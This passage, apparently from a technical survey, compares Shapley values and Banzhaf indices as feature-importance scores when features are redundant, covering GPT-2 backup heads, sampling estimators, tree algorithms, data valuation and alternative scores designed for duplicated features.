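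### What the two indices would give

Averaging over many coalitions is an old way to deal with backups. Neuroscientists face the problem when they infer a brain region's function from the effects of damage, since a healthy region may compensate for an injured one. In 2004 Alon Keinan and co-authors proposed multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which treats the regions as players and calculates their Shapley values from the effects of damaging several at once. Gong and colleagues mention a counterpart for artificial networks, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou's Neuron Shapley (2020), which averages a component's effect over many coalitions. Conditional co-ablation is narrower, because it measures how much components matter after one particular failure.

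The published figures for GPT-2 small are enough to calculate both indices if the three main heads are treated as one feature and the eight backups as another, with the rest of the model left in place. Removing the main heads lowers performance by 0.28 if the backups are present and by 1.30 − 0.30 = 1.00 if they are absent. The average, 0.64, is both the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index of the main heads, since the two indices are always equal when there are only two features. The same calculation gives 0.66 for the backups. Leave-one-out importance is less than half as large, at 0.28 for the main heads and 0.30 for the backups. Both indices therefore correct the underestimate from single ablation, but they cannot be compared with each other using this grouping.

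Scoring a backup head separately could give different results for the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index. The Banzhaf index includes or excludes each head by a coin toss, which leaves out all three main heads with probability 1/8. The Shapley value adds heads in random order, and a backup comes before all three main heads with probability 1/4. If a backup had an effect only when all three were absent, its Shapley value would be twice its Banzhaf index. The ratio would be far larger if any one of the eleven heads were enough for the task. A backup's Shapley value would then be 1/11, and its Banzhaf index would be $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.001.

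The real backups behave differently. Gong and colleagues removed the main heads one by one, starting with the most influential, and measured how much the margin then fell when they also removed a single backup.

| Main heads already removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average further fall from removing one backup | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.083 | 0.102 |
| Shapley weight | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
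| Banzhaf weight | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

If only the number of missing main heads matters, and the other backups stay in place, an average backup has a Shapley value of 0.073 and a Banzhaf index of 0.072. The two agree because its contribution grows almost in a straight line. Nor do the eight backups act like copies of one another. Without the main heads, removing the backups one at a time costs 0.102 each, or 0.82 for all eight, and removing them together costs 1.02. If any one of them were enough, the first figure would be near zero. For this circuit, then, the choice between the indices matters much less than the decision to look beyond single removals. (The estimate uses only one order of removal and ignores coalitions in which other backups are missing, so the small difference between 0.073 and 0.072 means nothing.)

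The values change if all 144 heads are players. The Banzhaf index then mostly reflects a head's effect in networks missing about half their heads, and such networks may be unable to do the task. A backup head can't restore performance if the heads that identify the repeated name are also missing. If a backup matters only when ten other heads are present and the three main heads are absent, its Banzhaf index is $1/2^{13}$, or 0.00012, and its Shapley value is $10!\,3!/14!$, or 0.00025. Both values are tiny, even though the backup would be important if the main heads failed in an otherwise intact model.

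The Shapley value retains some information about nearly intact networks, but it gives the same weight to nearly empty ones, and we may learn little about the working model from how those behave.

Random removal can also miss important combinations. Wang and colleagues checked whether their 26-head circuit behaved like the full model when both lost the same heads. The two agreed well for ten subsets chosen uniformly at random, which is how the Banzhaf index samples coalitions. They also agreed when any whole class of heads was removed. Wang and colleagues then searched for disagreement and found subsets for which the margins differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. An average over coalitions could be accurate without revealing such cases.

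Researchers can avoid damaging the whole network by scoring only a few heads and leaving the rest in place, as Aghilar and colleagues did, but the scores then depend on which heads they include. When Aghilar and colleagues increased the number of scored heads from ten to 26, the smallest contribution of head 8.6 fell from 0.320 to 0.016, and head 9.6 went from helping slightly on its own (0.153) to doing harm (−0.299).

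## Estimating the two indices: cost, noise and measured agreement

Measuring all 1,024 subsets of ten attention heads took about 21 minutes. Each extra head doubles the work, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. Unless a model's structure allows efficient exact calculation, as that of decision trees does, researchers have to estimate both indices from a sample of coalitions. Redundancy makes this harder, because adding a copy changes the result only when the coalition contains no other copy, and a sample may include no such coalitions.

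### Random orders and coin tosses

The standard way to estimate Shapley values follows their definition. The analyst adds the features one at a time in a random order and records how much each one changes the value of $v$. One order takes $n+1$ evaluations of $v$ and gives one observation for every feature.

To estimate the Banzhaf index of feature $i$, the analyst tosses a coin to decide whether to include each other feature, then evaluates $v$ on the resulting coalition with and without $i$. This takes two evaluations and gives an observation for only one feature. Wang and Jia proposed a method that needs fewer evaluations, maximum sample reuse, which tosses a coin for every feature and evaluates $v$ once per coalition. The estimate for $i$ is the average outcome of the sampled coalitions that contain $i$ minus the average outcome of those that don't, so every evaluation contributes to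 every feature's estimate. To bring all the estimates within $\varepsilon$ of the true values, the number of evaluations has to grow like $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$ with maximum sample reuse, compared with $(n \log n)/\varepsilon^2$ with the first method. Wang and Jia prove that no sampling distribution allows the same reuse for the Shapley value.

The reuse tends to make the estimate noisier. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* points out that the variance of this estimate grows with the square of $v(S)$, while the variance of the with-and-without comparison grows with the square of the feature's contribution, which is usually much smaller.

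### Twenty copies

Suppose there are 20 copies of a feature and any one of them is enough. In a random order, a copy makes a difference only if it comes first, which happens on average once in 20 orders. In a random subset, it makes a difference only if none of the other 19 are included, which happens on average once in $2^{19}$, or 524,288, subsets.

| For one copy | Random orders (Shapley) | Random subsets (Banzhaf) |
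|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.05 | 0.0000019 |
| Times it matters in 1,000 observations | 50 | 0.002 |
| Standard error after 1,000 observations | 0.007 | 0.00004 |
| Observations for a 10% relative error | 1,900 | 52 million |

An ordinary Banzhaf sample therefore gives a copy a score of exactly zero. The error is only two millionths, which is excellent by the usual standard, but the same sample also gives zero to a feature that does nothing. Sampling thus hides the difference between a copy, whose exact Banzhaf index is positive, and an idle feature, whose exact index is zero. In practice, the Banzhaf index is the score that vanishes for a heavily duplicated feature, which is the opposite of the common claim.

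Sample reuse produces noisy estimates instead of zeros. If the model also has an unrelated feature that adds 1 whenever it is present, each copy's estimate after 1,000 evaluations has a standard error of about 0.03, more than 10,000 times the copy's true score. About half of the copies will therefore get negative estimates and appear harmful.

Random subsets work better than random orders for features that matter in middle-sized coalitions. Under majority rule with 101 features, a feature is decisive in 8% of random subsets but 1% of random orders.

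An analyst can estimate either index by drawing coalitions from a distribution other than the index's own and multiplying each contribution by the coalition's weight in the index, divided by its probability of being drawn. With 20 features, converting random orders into a Banzhaf estimate requires multipliers of at most 3.5, the same limit that applies to the ratio of the two indices. The copy's Banzhaf index then needs about 1,900 orders for a 10% error, instead of 52 million subsets. Converting random subsets into a Shapley estimate requires multipliers of up to 26,000, and the one coalition that matters would probably still be missing from the sample. Random orders are therefore the safer choice for either index when heavy redundancy is likely.

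### Agreement on decision trees

A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions about the features, and the answers lead to a leaf that stores the prediction. A boosted model adds up the predictions of many small trees. In *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) calculated both indices for boosted models and single deep trees on four data sets. At each question, they followed the record's answer if the coalition contained the feature; otherwise they followed both branches and averaged the results, weighted by the number of training records that went each way. When the features are independent, this gives the interventional value function.

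They compared rankings by the number of swaps needed to turn one into the other, averaged over records.

| Data set (columns) | Model, depth | Swaps in top 3 | Swaps in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices (13) | Boosted, 6 | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| NHANES health survey (79) | Boosted, 4 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Health insurance (14) | Boosted, 4 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Flight delays (647) | Boosted, 10 | 0.23 | 3.08 |
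| Boston house prices | Single tree, 10 | 0.08 | 1.73 |
| NHANES health survey | Single tree, 40 | 0.33 | 4.33 |
| Health insurance | Single tree, 60 | 1.10 | 6.79 |
| Flight delays | Single tree, 100 | 0.84 | 6.39 |

Karczmarz, Michalak and colleagues also averaged the absolute scores over all records. For three of the four boosted models, the top features then had the same ranking under both indices. The published version, *Improved feature importance computation for tree models based on the Banzhaf value* (2022), concludes that the two methods give "essentially the same average importance scores".

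Averages over records can hide large differences between the two indices. A theorem in the 2021 version covers models in which all the features are yes/no, every combination is equally likely, and each feature always pushes the prediction in the same direction. In these models, a feature's average absolute score is half the average change in the prediction when someone flips the feature, whatever the coalition weights. For example, if such a model outputs 1 when any of ten independent sensors is on and 0 otherwise, each sensor's average absolute score is 1/1,024 on both indices. But for the record in which all ten are off, each sensor has a Shapley value of −0.100 and a Banzhaf index of −0.038.

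These tests were also unlikely to show a difference between the two indices on redundant features. Karczmarz and colleagues didn't choose the data sets for redundancy or add duplicate columns, and boosted trees hide much of the redundancy that is there. Once a tree has split on temperature in Celsius, repeating the split in Fahrenheit doesn't improve it, so different trees tend to use different copies. If no tree uses both, the copies' contributions add up, as they did in the averaging model, and the duplication itself doesn't make the indices differ. They can still differ because of how a copy combines with the other features in its own tree.

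Shallow trees limit the disagreement further. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect that leaf's share of the prediction, and adding a given feature always moves that share in the same direction, if at all. With four features on a path, the two indices for that share can differ by at most a factor of 2. They can differ by more for the whole prediction, because values from different leaves can cancel when added.

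The flight data come closest to a test of redundancy. Most of their 647 columns are yes/no indicators for a particular airline or airport, so if a flight left from Atlanta, all the other departure columns must be "no". The boosted model trained on these data showed the most disagreement, but it also had the deepest trees, so the cause is unclear.

### Running times and rounding errors

Karczmarz and colleagues favoured the Banzhaf index more for its speed and numerical accuracy than for any difference in the explanations. With $T$ trees of at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, the standard Shapley algorithm, TreeSHAP, takes time of order $TLD^2 + n$. They reduced this to $TLD + n$ for Shapley values and $TL + n$ for the Banzhaf index. Shapley weights depend on coalition size, so a Shapley algorithm has to track a separate number for each size along every path, while a Banzhaf algorithm tracks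 only one. On the flight data, the Banzhaf calculation took 13 minutes for the boosted model and 14 minutes for the single tree, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes and 5 hours 9 minutes for the SHAP package.

The Shapley algorithms also accumulated rounding errors. On an artificial tree in which only one feature mattered, these errors overwhelmed the result beyond a depth of about 50, while the Banzhaf errors stayed negligible. Two implementations of the Shapley value ordered the top ten features of the NHANES boosted model differently, even though its trees had a depth of only 4. Karczmarz and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between the two indices on single deep trees to rounding. That is plausible, but deeper trees also let more features interact, which would make the exact indices differ too.

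Later work confirms the problem and largely solves it. Shapley values should add up to the whole effect, so any discrepancy is an error. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports discrepancies of about $10^9$ for the SHAP package on text classifiers with trees of depth 100, and at most $10^{-13}$ for its own method. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) reports that Linear TreeShap, a faster Shapley algorithm, could have errors $10^{15}$ times larger than those of the paper's own stable alternative.

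*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) computes the Shapley value as the area under the curve $g_i(t)$. It takes a weighted average of the curve's heights at eight fixed values of $t$, and each height is a Banzhaf index with a different presence probability. The result is exact if no path has more than 16 different features, and in the paper's tests it was accurate to machine precision for deeper trees as well. The method ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on ordinary processors, and XGBoost, a popular package for boosted trees, has adopted it. A Shapley value for a tree model now takes roughly as much computation as eight Banzhaf indices at any practical depth, so speed and rounding are no longer strong reasons to prefer the Banzhaf index.

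Scores can be calculated accurately from unreliable inputs. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps a tree's splits fixed and calculates how far the scores could move if a few more training records of unknown class reached its leaves. It finds that some records' Shapley values are very sensitive to such additions. The method also works for the Banzhaf index, because both indices are weighted sums of the leaf values.

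### Data Banzhaf and the safety margin

The best-known argument that the Banzhaf index is more robust concerns training examples, not features. A neural network's accuracy depends partly on chance, such as the order in which it processes its training examples. Wang and Jia scored 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in this randomness. The average rank correlation between runs (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.001 for leave-one-out importance, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf index.

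Their explanation uses a quantity they call the safety margin. Take two examples $i$ and $j$ such that, at every coalition size, $i$ adds on average at least $\tau$ more than $j$. Now change the values of the coalitions, and measure the total change by the square root of the sum of squares. The safety margin is the smallest total change that could reverse the order of some such pair. It is $\tau$ for leave-one-out importance, $2^{n/2-1}\tau$ for the Banzhaf index, and

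$$\frac{(n-1)\,\tau}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \binom{n-2}{k-1}^{-1}}}$$

for the Shapley value. With 20 examples, these margins are $\tau$, $512\tau$ and $13\tau$.

The Banzhaf index has the largest margin of any semivalue, meaning that it takes the largest change in coalition values to reverse its ranking of features. A ranking is easiest to reverse by changing the values of the coalitions with the most weight. If an index concentrates its weight on a few coalitions, as leave-one-out importance does, small changes to their values can reverse the ranking. The Banzhaf index weights all coalitions equally, so changing the value of one has no more effect than changing the value of another.

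The theorem is of little help with redundancy, because it covers only pairs in which one example is better at every coalition size. Every semivalue ranks such a pair the same way when there is no noise. The theorem doesn't apply to the five copies and the unique feature that the two indices rank in opposite orders, because a copy adds more to the empty coalition and the unique feature adds more to any coalition that already has a copy. So the safety margin cannot show which index is right when they disagree.

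For pure copies, the Shapley value is more robust to noise than the Banzhaf index, relative to its size. Suppose an analyst measures every coalition of 20 copies once, and each measurement has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each copy then has a Shapley value of 0.05 with an error of about 0.001, and a Banzhaf index of about 0.000002 with an error of about 0.00002. The Shapley value is therefore about 50 times its error, while the Banzhaf index is only about a tenth of its error.

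A score can also give the same ranking in every run without being accurate. Wang and Jia used a better test, in which the right answers were known. They flipped the labels of 10% of the examples in each of 13 data sets and checked whether those examples received the lowest scores. The Banzhaf index did better than the Shapley value on eight data sets, worse on four and equally well on one. Some of its losses were large. On a fraud data set, its F1 score was 0.47, compared with 0.65 for the Shapley value. The F1 score combines the share of mislabelled examples that were found with the share of flagged examples that were mislabelled.

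Even Banzhaf's advantage in stability depends on the data. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) examines how much rankings change when users choose a different measure of model performance. Banzhaf rankings were clearly more stable than Shapley rankings on Titanic passenger data, but about equally stable on a breast cancer data set.

### Newer estimators

*Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) estimates Banzhaf indices by regression. It samples coalitions by including each feature with probability 1/2, pairs each coalition with its complement, and fits a linear model that predicts the outcome from which features are present. With all $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ features, the coefficients are exactly the Banzhaf indices. On eight data sets with 8 to 241 features, using 20 evaluations per feature, the median relative squared error was at most 0.0012.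 It was 0.002 to 0.017 for simple sampling and 0.037 to 0.055 for sample reuse, despite the latter's better theoretical guarantee.

These figures barely measure accuracy on redundant features. The relative error is the total squared error divided by the sum of the squared indices, so features with large scores dominate it. If a model had 20 interchangeable copies of one feature and a unique feature with a Banzhaf index of 0.1, estimating every copy's index as zero would produce a relative error below one in 100 million. Kernel Banzhaf would almost certainly give those zero estimates, because nearly every sampled subset contains at least one copy, and so does its complement.

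The estimator's accuracy guarantee weakens as the game departs from a simple sum of separate contributions, as it does when features are redundant. Liu and colleagues measure this departure with a ratio whose median was about 100 in their experiments. For 20 copies of a feature, any one of which is enough on its own, the ratio is about 55 billion.

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators* allows more flexible models. It fits a simpler function $f$, such as a set of boosted trees, to the sampled outcomes, calculates the indices of $f$ exactly, and corrects them using the sampled differences between $v$ and $f$. For Shapley values, the error was up to 11 times lower than with random orders and up to 3.4 times lower than with the best earlier method. For other indices of the same general kind, it was up to 390 times lower. The tree version needs a fairly large sample to work well. Trees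 can in principle learn that any one copy is enough, but only if the sample includes coalitions with no copies.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, extended this approach from single features to groups. For two features, the interaction is the average of

$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S),$$

which is negative when $i$ and $j$ are substitutes. It can therefore reveal redundancy that the individual scores conceal. Across 54 data sets, their method had lower errors than the best earlier ones with both small and large samples. The correction step helped with single features but could make estimates for larger groups worse, and they recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 features. Heavy duplication remains a problem for the Banzhaf version. With 20 copies, the interaction between any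 two is −1/19 with Shapley weights and −1/262,144 with Banzhaf weights.

Exact algorithms account for the coalitions that sampling misses. Zhang and colleagues calculate exact Banzhaf indices for nearest-neighbour classifiers in time proportional to $nk^2$, where $n$ is the number of training points and $k$ the number of neighbours that vote. A training point with many substitutes then keeps its tiny score instead of receiving a sampled estimate of zero. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) computes both indices in linear time for functions written as certain weighted logical formulas.

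Zhang and colleagues also give an example that favours the Banzhaf index. They added randomly labelled points in a distant corner of their two-dimensional data. This did not change the original points' Banzhaf indices, but it lowered their total Shapley value by more than 25%, even though the new points affected a prediction only when few nearer points were present.

### Which ranking is more accurate?

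Li and colleagues note that earlier experiments found no semivalue that was best for ranking on every data set. They also prove a limit on all semivalues. A model with $n$ features has $2^n$ coalition values, and any score that is linear in those values reduces them to $n$ numbers. For some pairs of feature sets, no comparison based on the scores then beats guessing in the worst case. A simple example of the lost information is the difference between ten copies and ten required features, which receive identical scores on each index.

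Direct evidence on correlated features is scarce. *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (2026) compares two tests for finding which of two sensors has an anomaly, one based on Shapley values and one that examines each sensor alone. The tests are identical when the readings are independent. For normally distributed readings, the Shapley test makes more errors in some cases with strong negative correlation and fewer in some with strong positive correlation. Strong positive correlation is the closest case to duplicate features, so the lower error rate there modestly supports averaging over coalitions when features are redundant. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index are equal for two sensors, so comparing their performance would require at least three.

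## Scores designed for redundant features

A feature's Shapley value or Banzhaf index shrinks when someone copies the feature, even when the score is computed exactly. Several researchers have therefore proposed other scores. Most of these use the same marginal contributions but replace their average with something else, such as the largest or smallest contribution. Each score fails some reasonable requirement for how to treat copies, because some of these requirements contradict one another.

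### Why no score can have everything

No score can satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the requirement that copying a feature never lowers its importance. If a single feature produces an outcome worth 1, efficiency requires its score to be 1. If there are instead $k \geq 2$ identical features, any one of which is enough, the outcome is still worth 1. Symmetry makes their scores equal and efficiency makes them add up to 1, so each feature scores $1/k$. But if copying must never lower a feature's importance, each must score at least 1, which makes the total at least $k$.

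The Shapley value satisfies symmetry and efficiency, so copying a feature lowers its score. The Banzhaf index and leave-one-out importance don't satisfy efficiency, but copying a feature lowers its score under them too. Dropping symmetry would mean crediting one copy over the others, perhaps the first, but the value function doesn't record which copy came first.

In *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) use copies of a feature to derive a contradiction without assuming symmetry or efficiency. They require a feature to have the same importance in the data as in any model that predicts the data perfectly. Suppose a data set lists height in centimetres and in inches, and height determines the outcome. One perfect model uses only the centimetres and another uses only the inches. A feature that a model ignores must score zero in that model,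 so each column scores zero in one of the two models. Each column's score in the data must equal its score in both models, so both columns score zero in the data even though height determines the outcome.

The requirement that ties the data to the model is the obvious one to drop, since interventional scores can differ between models that make the same predictions on every real record. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) separates two other aims, finding all the inputs that carry a signal and selecting the smallest set of inputs without redundancy. A geneticist looking for genes linked to a disease would want every gene that carries the signal to score highly, including redundant ones. Someone choosing which blood tests to pay for would want to know which ones they can skip.

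### Taking the largest contribution

Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, designed a score for the geneticist. Genes that always vary together carry the same information about a disease, so in their view these genes are equally important, however many of them the scientist happened to measure. They assume a monotone value function and propose three axioms:

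- A feature's score is at least its leave-one-out importance.
- Removing other features from the data never raises its score.
- The score is the smallest one that obeys the other two axioms.

Only one score satisfies all three, the largest marginal contribution:

$$\max_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \Delta_i(S).$$

To see why, we can remove every feature except $i$ and the members of any coalition $S$. In this smaller data set, the leave-one-out importance of $i$ is $\Delta_i(S)$, so the score of $i$ is at least $\Delta_i(S)$. Restoring the other features cannot lower the score. Since this holds for every $S$, the score in the full data is at least the largest contribution of $i$, and by the last axiom the two are equal.

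Adding a copy leaves every score unchanged, because the coalitions without the copy are still considered and the new ones produce no larger contribution. In an example from Catav and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if feature 1 is on and at least one of features 2 and 3 is on. Each feature is on half the time, and a coalition's value is the information it gives about the outcome, in bits. Catav and colleagues then add three copies of feature 1. The Shapley values below are theirs, and the other scores follow from the same contributions.

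| Score | Before: feature 1 | Before: feature 2 or 3 | After: each of 4 copies of feature 1 | After: feature 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Banzhaf | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Largest contribution | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Copying the most important of the three features moves it below the other two under both the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, and it falls further under the Banzhaf index. Scoring each feature by its largest contribution keeps the original order.

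The drawback of scoring a feature by its largest contribution is that the score gives little idea of how much the feature matters. In a monotone yes/no game, every feature with at least one swing scores 1, so the score is equivalent to the NESS test. Each of ten copies of a feature, each of ten features that are all required, and each member of a 101-person majority vote scores 1. The maximum also covers the empty coalition, so the score is at least what the feature achieves alone. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that such standalone scores can be high for a feature that merely correlates with the real signal.

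Harel and colleagues prove that the largest contribution also breaks the rule that a feature's score for a whole data set should be the mean of its scores for the individual records. Their example, with its arithmetic corrected, has two records and two features. The values are 0, 0, 1 and 2 for one record and 0, 1, 1 and 1 for the other, with neither feature, the first alone, the second alone and both, respectively. The first feature's largest contribution is 1 in each record, so the mean is 1. But the averaged values are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and its largest contribution to those is 0.5. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index obey the rule because they are linear.

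Catav and colleagues tested their score, the largest contribution, on data from 571 breast cancer patients, using 50 genes to predict which of four subtypes each patient had. They graded each ranking by how highly it placed genes that biologists link to breast cancer, with 1 as a perfect grade. For the top three genes, the largest contribution got 1.00, the Shapley value 0.77 and leave-one-out importance 0.30. But scoring each gene alone also got 1.00, so this test gives little reason to search through larger coalitions. For the top 20 genes, the largest contribution and the Shapley value tied at 0.88.

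They then added three copies of each method's top gene. The top three genes stayed the same when ranked by largest contribution, but when ranked by Shapley value, the copied gene fell and the gene that had been third rose to first. This mostly confirms the theorem on noisy data.

### Removing the overlap first

Searching for the largest contribution takes about as many model fits as there are coalitions. Janssen, Guan and Robeva avoid this search in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2023). To score feature $i$, they remove the part of every other feature that depends on $i$, then measure the leave-one-out importance of $i$ among the resulting features. With linear regression, for example, they replace each other feature $x_k$ by $x_k - b_k x_i$, where $b_k$ is the slope that best predicts $x_k$ from $x_i$. An exact copy of $x_i$ becomes a constant and can no longer substitute for $x_i$,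 so $x_i$ gets full credit. In one hour, this method scored about 4,000 features, compared with 19 for an exact search.

Janssen and colleagues repeated the breast cancer test with ten genes known to matter and 40 whose values they had shuffled among patients. A gene's score counted as correct if its median was positive for an unshuffled gene or exactly zero for a shuffled one. Ultra-marginal importance with linear regression was correct for 98% of the genes. The largest contribution was correct for 20%, because it gave all 40 shuffled genes a positive score. This is expected, because the maximum of many noisy estimates tends to be positive even if every true contribution is zero. The result is weaker evidence against the largest contribution than it looks, since both methods ranked the ten unshuffled genes in a similar order. Ultra-marginal scores also varied much more from run to run.

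Janssen and colleagues want a feature to score above zero if and only if it causes the outcome, results from it, or shares a cause with it. In another of their simulations, the score gave most of the importance to $x_4$, an effect of the outcome, and almost none to $x_2$, which has no such connection. Yet $x_2$ helps to predict the outcome, because a third feature is the sum of $x_2$ and a hidden cause of the outcome, and subtracting $x_2$ reveals that cause. Scoring features by their largest contribution gave more than half of the total to $x_2$ and a feature closely related to it. Janssen and colleagues count this as a failure, but it isn't one if the goal is to measure how much a feature helps prediction. Neither score is a reliable measure of causal influence, since an effect of the outcome, such as $x_4$, cannot influence it.

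### Taking the smallest contribution

Someone choosing which features to discard needs redundant ones to score low. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) scores each feature by its smallest marginal contribution, which is zero for every copy of a duplicated feature. Its main assumption is null monotonicity: if a feature adds nothing to one coalition, it adds nothing to any larger coalition containing that one. This is weaker than diminishing returns, because a nonzero contribution can still grow as the coalition does.

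Under null monotonicity, and if no contribution is negative, a feature's smallest contribution is zero exactly when its leave-one-out importance is zero. Leave-one-out importance is the feature's contribution to the coalition of all the other features, so if it is zero, the smallest contribution is zero. Conversely, if the feature contributes zero to any coalition, null monotonicity implies that it also contributes zero to the coalition of all the other features.

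Zheng and Raskutti illustrate how their score differs from the Shapley value with a chain of three features. Feature 2 is feature 1 plus random noise, feature 3 is feature 2 plus noise, and the outcome is feature 3 plus noise. A coalition's value is the variance it explains, which is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the highest-numbered feature in it. Feature 1 therefore adds 1 to the empty coalition and nothing to any other. Zheng and Raskutti give the Shapley values, and the other values can be calculated from the same contributions.

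| Score | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 | 3 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 3/4 | 7/4 | 11/4 |
| Smallest contribution | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest contribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Features 1 and 2 are redundant given feature 3, but both indices give them positive scores, and feature 1's Shapley value is larger than its Banzhaf index. Scores of zero for these two features are right for someone who only wants to predict the outcome and can measure feature 3. They are wrong as a description of causes, because feature 1 starts the chain, and raising it by one unit raises the outcome by one unit, as raising feature 3 does.

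Exact copies create a different problem. If the data include temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, each column's smallest contribution is zero, so an analyst who drops every feature with a score of zero loses temperature altogether. Zheng and Raskutti's definition of the features worth keeping assumes there is only one smallest sufficient set, which rules out exact copies. Dropping one feature at a time and recalculating the scores also avoids the problem.

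Null monotonicity can fail too. If two features are both required, each adds nothing to the empty coalition, so each has a smallest contribution of zero although its leave-one-out importance is 1. Zheng and Raskutti try to exclude such cases by assuming that features are independent of the outcome only where the causal graph implies it, and that the outcome does not cause any feature. These assumptions are not enough if a common cause is missing from the data, as an example from Harel and colleagues shows. Smoking causes cancer and also leads people to chew gum, and doctors recommend gum for earache. Earache alone does not help predict cancer. But among gum chewers, those without earache are more likely to be smokers, so earache helps predict cancer once gum chewing is known. If smoking is not in the data, earache has a smallest contribution of zero and still improves the prediction.

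If the smallest contribution and leave-one-out importance select the same features in theory, any reason to prefer the former must be statistical. A feature must pass the test in every sampled order, so a single estimate that is too high by chance cannot get it selected. Zheng and Raskutti simulated four kinds of outcome, using 3,000 records and 20 features, eight or ten of which mattered. They measured stability by the average overlap between the sets of features selected in different runs, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap was 0.78 to 0.98 for the smallest contribution and 0.67 to 0.74 for leave-one-out testing. Repeating the leave-one-out test on random halves of the data raised its overlap to between 0.72 and 1.00, so the smallest contribution's remaining advantage was mostly speed. With small samples, leave-one-out testing was more accurate.

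The strict test can also discard useful features. When random forests were used to predict California house prices, it kept only income, latitude and longitude. The squared error was 8% higher than with the seven features that leave-one-out testing kept most often.

*MCIR* (2026) has a similar aim but compares each feature only with those it depends on most strongly. Its advantage was clearest on data with deliberately added near-duplicates. On real data, its results against SHAP and other scores were mixed.

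### Scoring pairs

The pairwise interactions mentioned earlier can show which features duplicate each other, which a single score per feature cannot. The interaction between two features is the average, over coalitions of the other features, of how much the presence of one changes the other's marginal contribution. *Faith-Shap* (2022) describes how Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens derived Shapley and Banzhaf versions from two sets of axioms that differ only in the score they require for single features.

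When any one of $k$ copies is enough, this change is $-1$ if the coalition contains no other copy, and 0 otherwise. If each other feature is present with probability $t$, the remaining $k-2$ copies are all absent with probability $(1-t)^{k-2}$. As with single features, the Banzhaf version is the height of the curve at $t = 1/2$, and Wettenstein and colleagues prove that the Shapley version is the area under it. The interaction between two copies is therefore

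$$\text{Shapley: } -\frac{1}{k-1} \qquad\qquad \text{Banzhaf: } -\frac{1}{2^{k-2}}.$$

Both are −1 for two copies, but for ten copies they are −0.11 and −0.004.

In the chain, the two versions agree because, for each pair, there is only one other feature to include or leave out. The interaction is −1/2 between features 1 and 2 and between features 1 and 3, and −3/2 between features 2 and 3. Features 2 and 3 explain the most and also overlap the most, which can't be seen from their individual scores.

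*Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) follows the usual interpretation of a negative interaction as redundancy and a positive one as complementarity. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) argues that a negative interaction can also mean that one feature switches the other off. For example, two redundant smoke sensors give values of 0, 1, 1 and 1 with neither, the first, the second and both present. A sensor and a mute button give 0, 1, 0 and 0 in the same order. The interaction is −1 in both cases, although the mute button does not duplicate the sensor.

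An interaction of zero can also mislead. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) considers a rule that requires at least $q$ of $n$ features. Two features are complements when $q-2$ others are present, because only both together reach the threshold. They are substitutes when $q-1$ others are present. The Shapley version gives these two coalition sizes equal weight, so for any $q$ from 2 to $n-1$ the interaction is exactly zero. The Banzhaf version is

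$$\frac{1}{2^{n-2}}\left[\binom{n-2}{q-2} - \binom{n-2}{q-1}\right],$$

which is negative when $2q < n+1$. (The paper prints $n+3$, but the formula gives $n+1$.) If a machine needs three of its ten parts, the Banzhaf interaction is −0.08 and correctly signals spare capacity, while the Shapley interaction is 0. If it needs eight of the ten, the Banzhaf interaction is +0.08, even though two parts are still spare.

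### Learning the weights from data

*WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) keeps the average but lets the data determine how much each coalition size counts. Kwon and Zou calculate a feature's average contribution at every coalition size, then try 13 sets of weights. These include the Shapley weights, as well as sets that count only the feature's contribution on its own or only its leave-one-out importance. For each set, they reveal a record's features to the model from the highest-ranked to the lowest, measure after each step how far the expected prediction is from the prediction with all features, and add up these errors. They keep the set with the smallest total.

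One simulation used a linear model with 100 features and a correlation of 0.6 between any two. The total error was 1.65 for the Shapley value, 1.49 for leave-one-out importance and 0.77 for the learned weights. Leave-one-out importance ordered the features better than the Shapley value but was the hardest to estimate accurately, and the learned weights were a compromise between the two.

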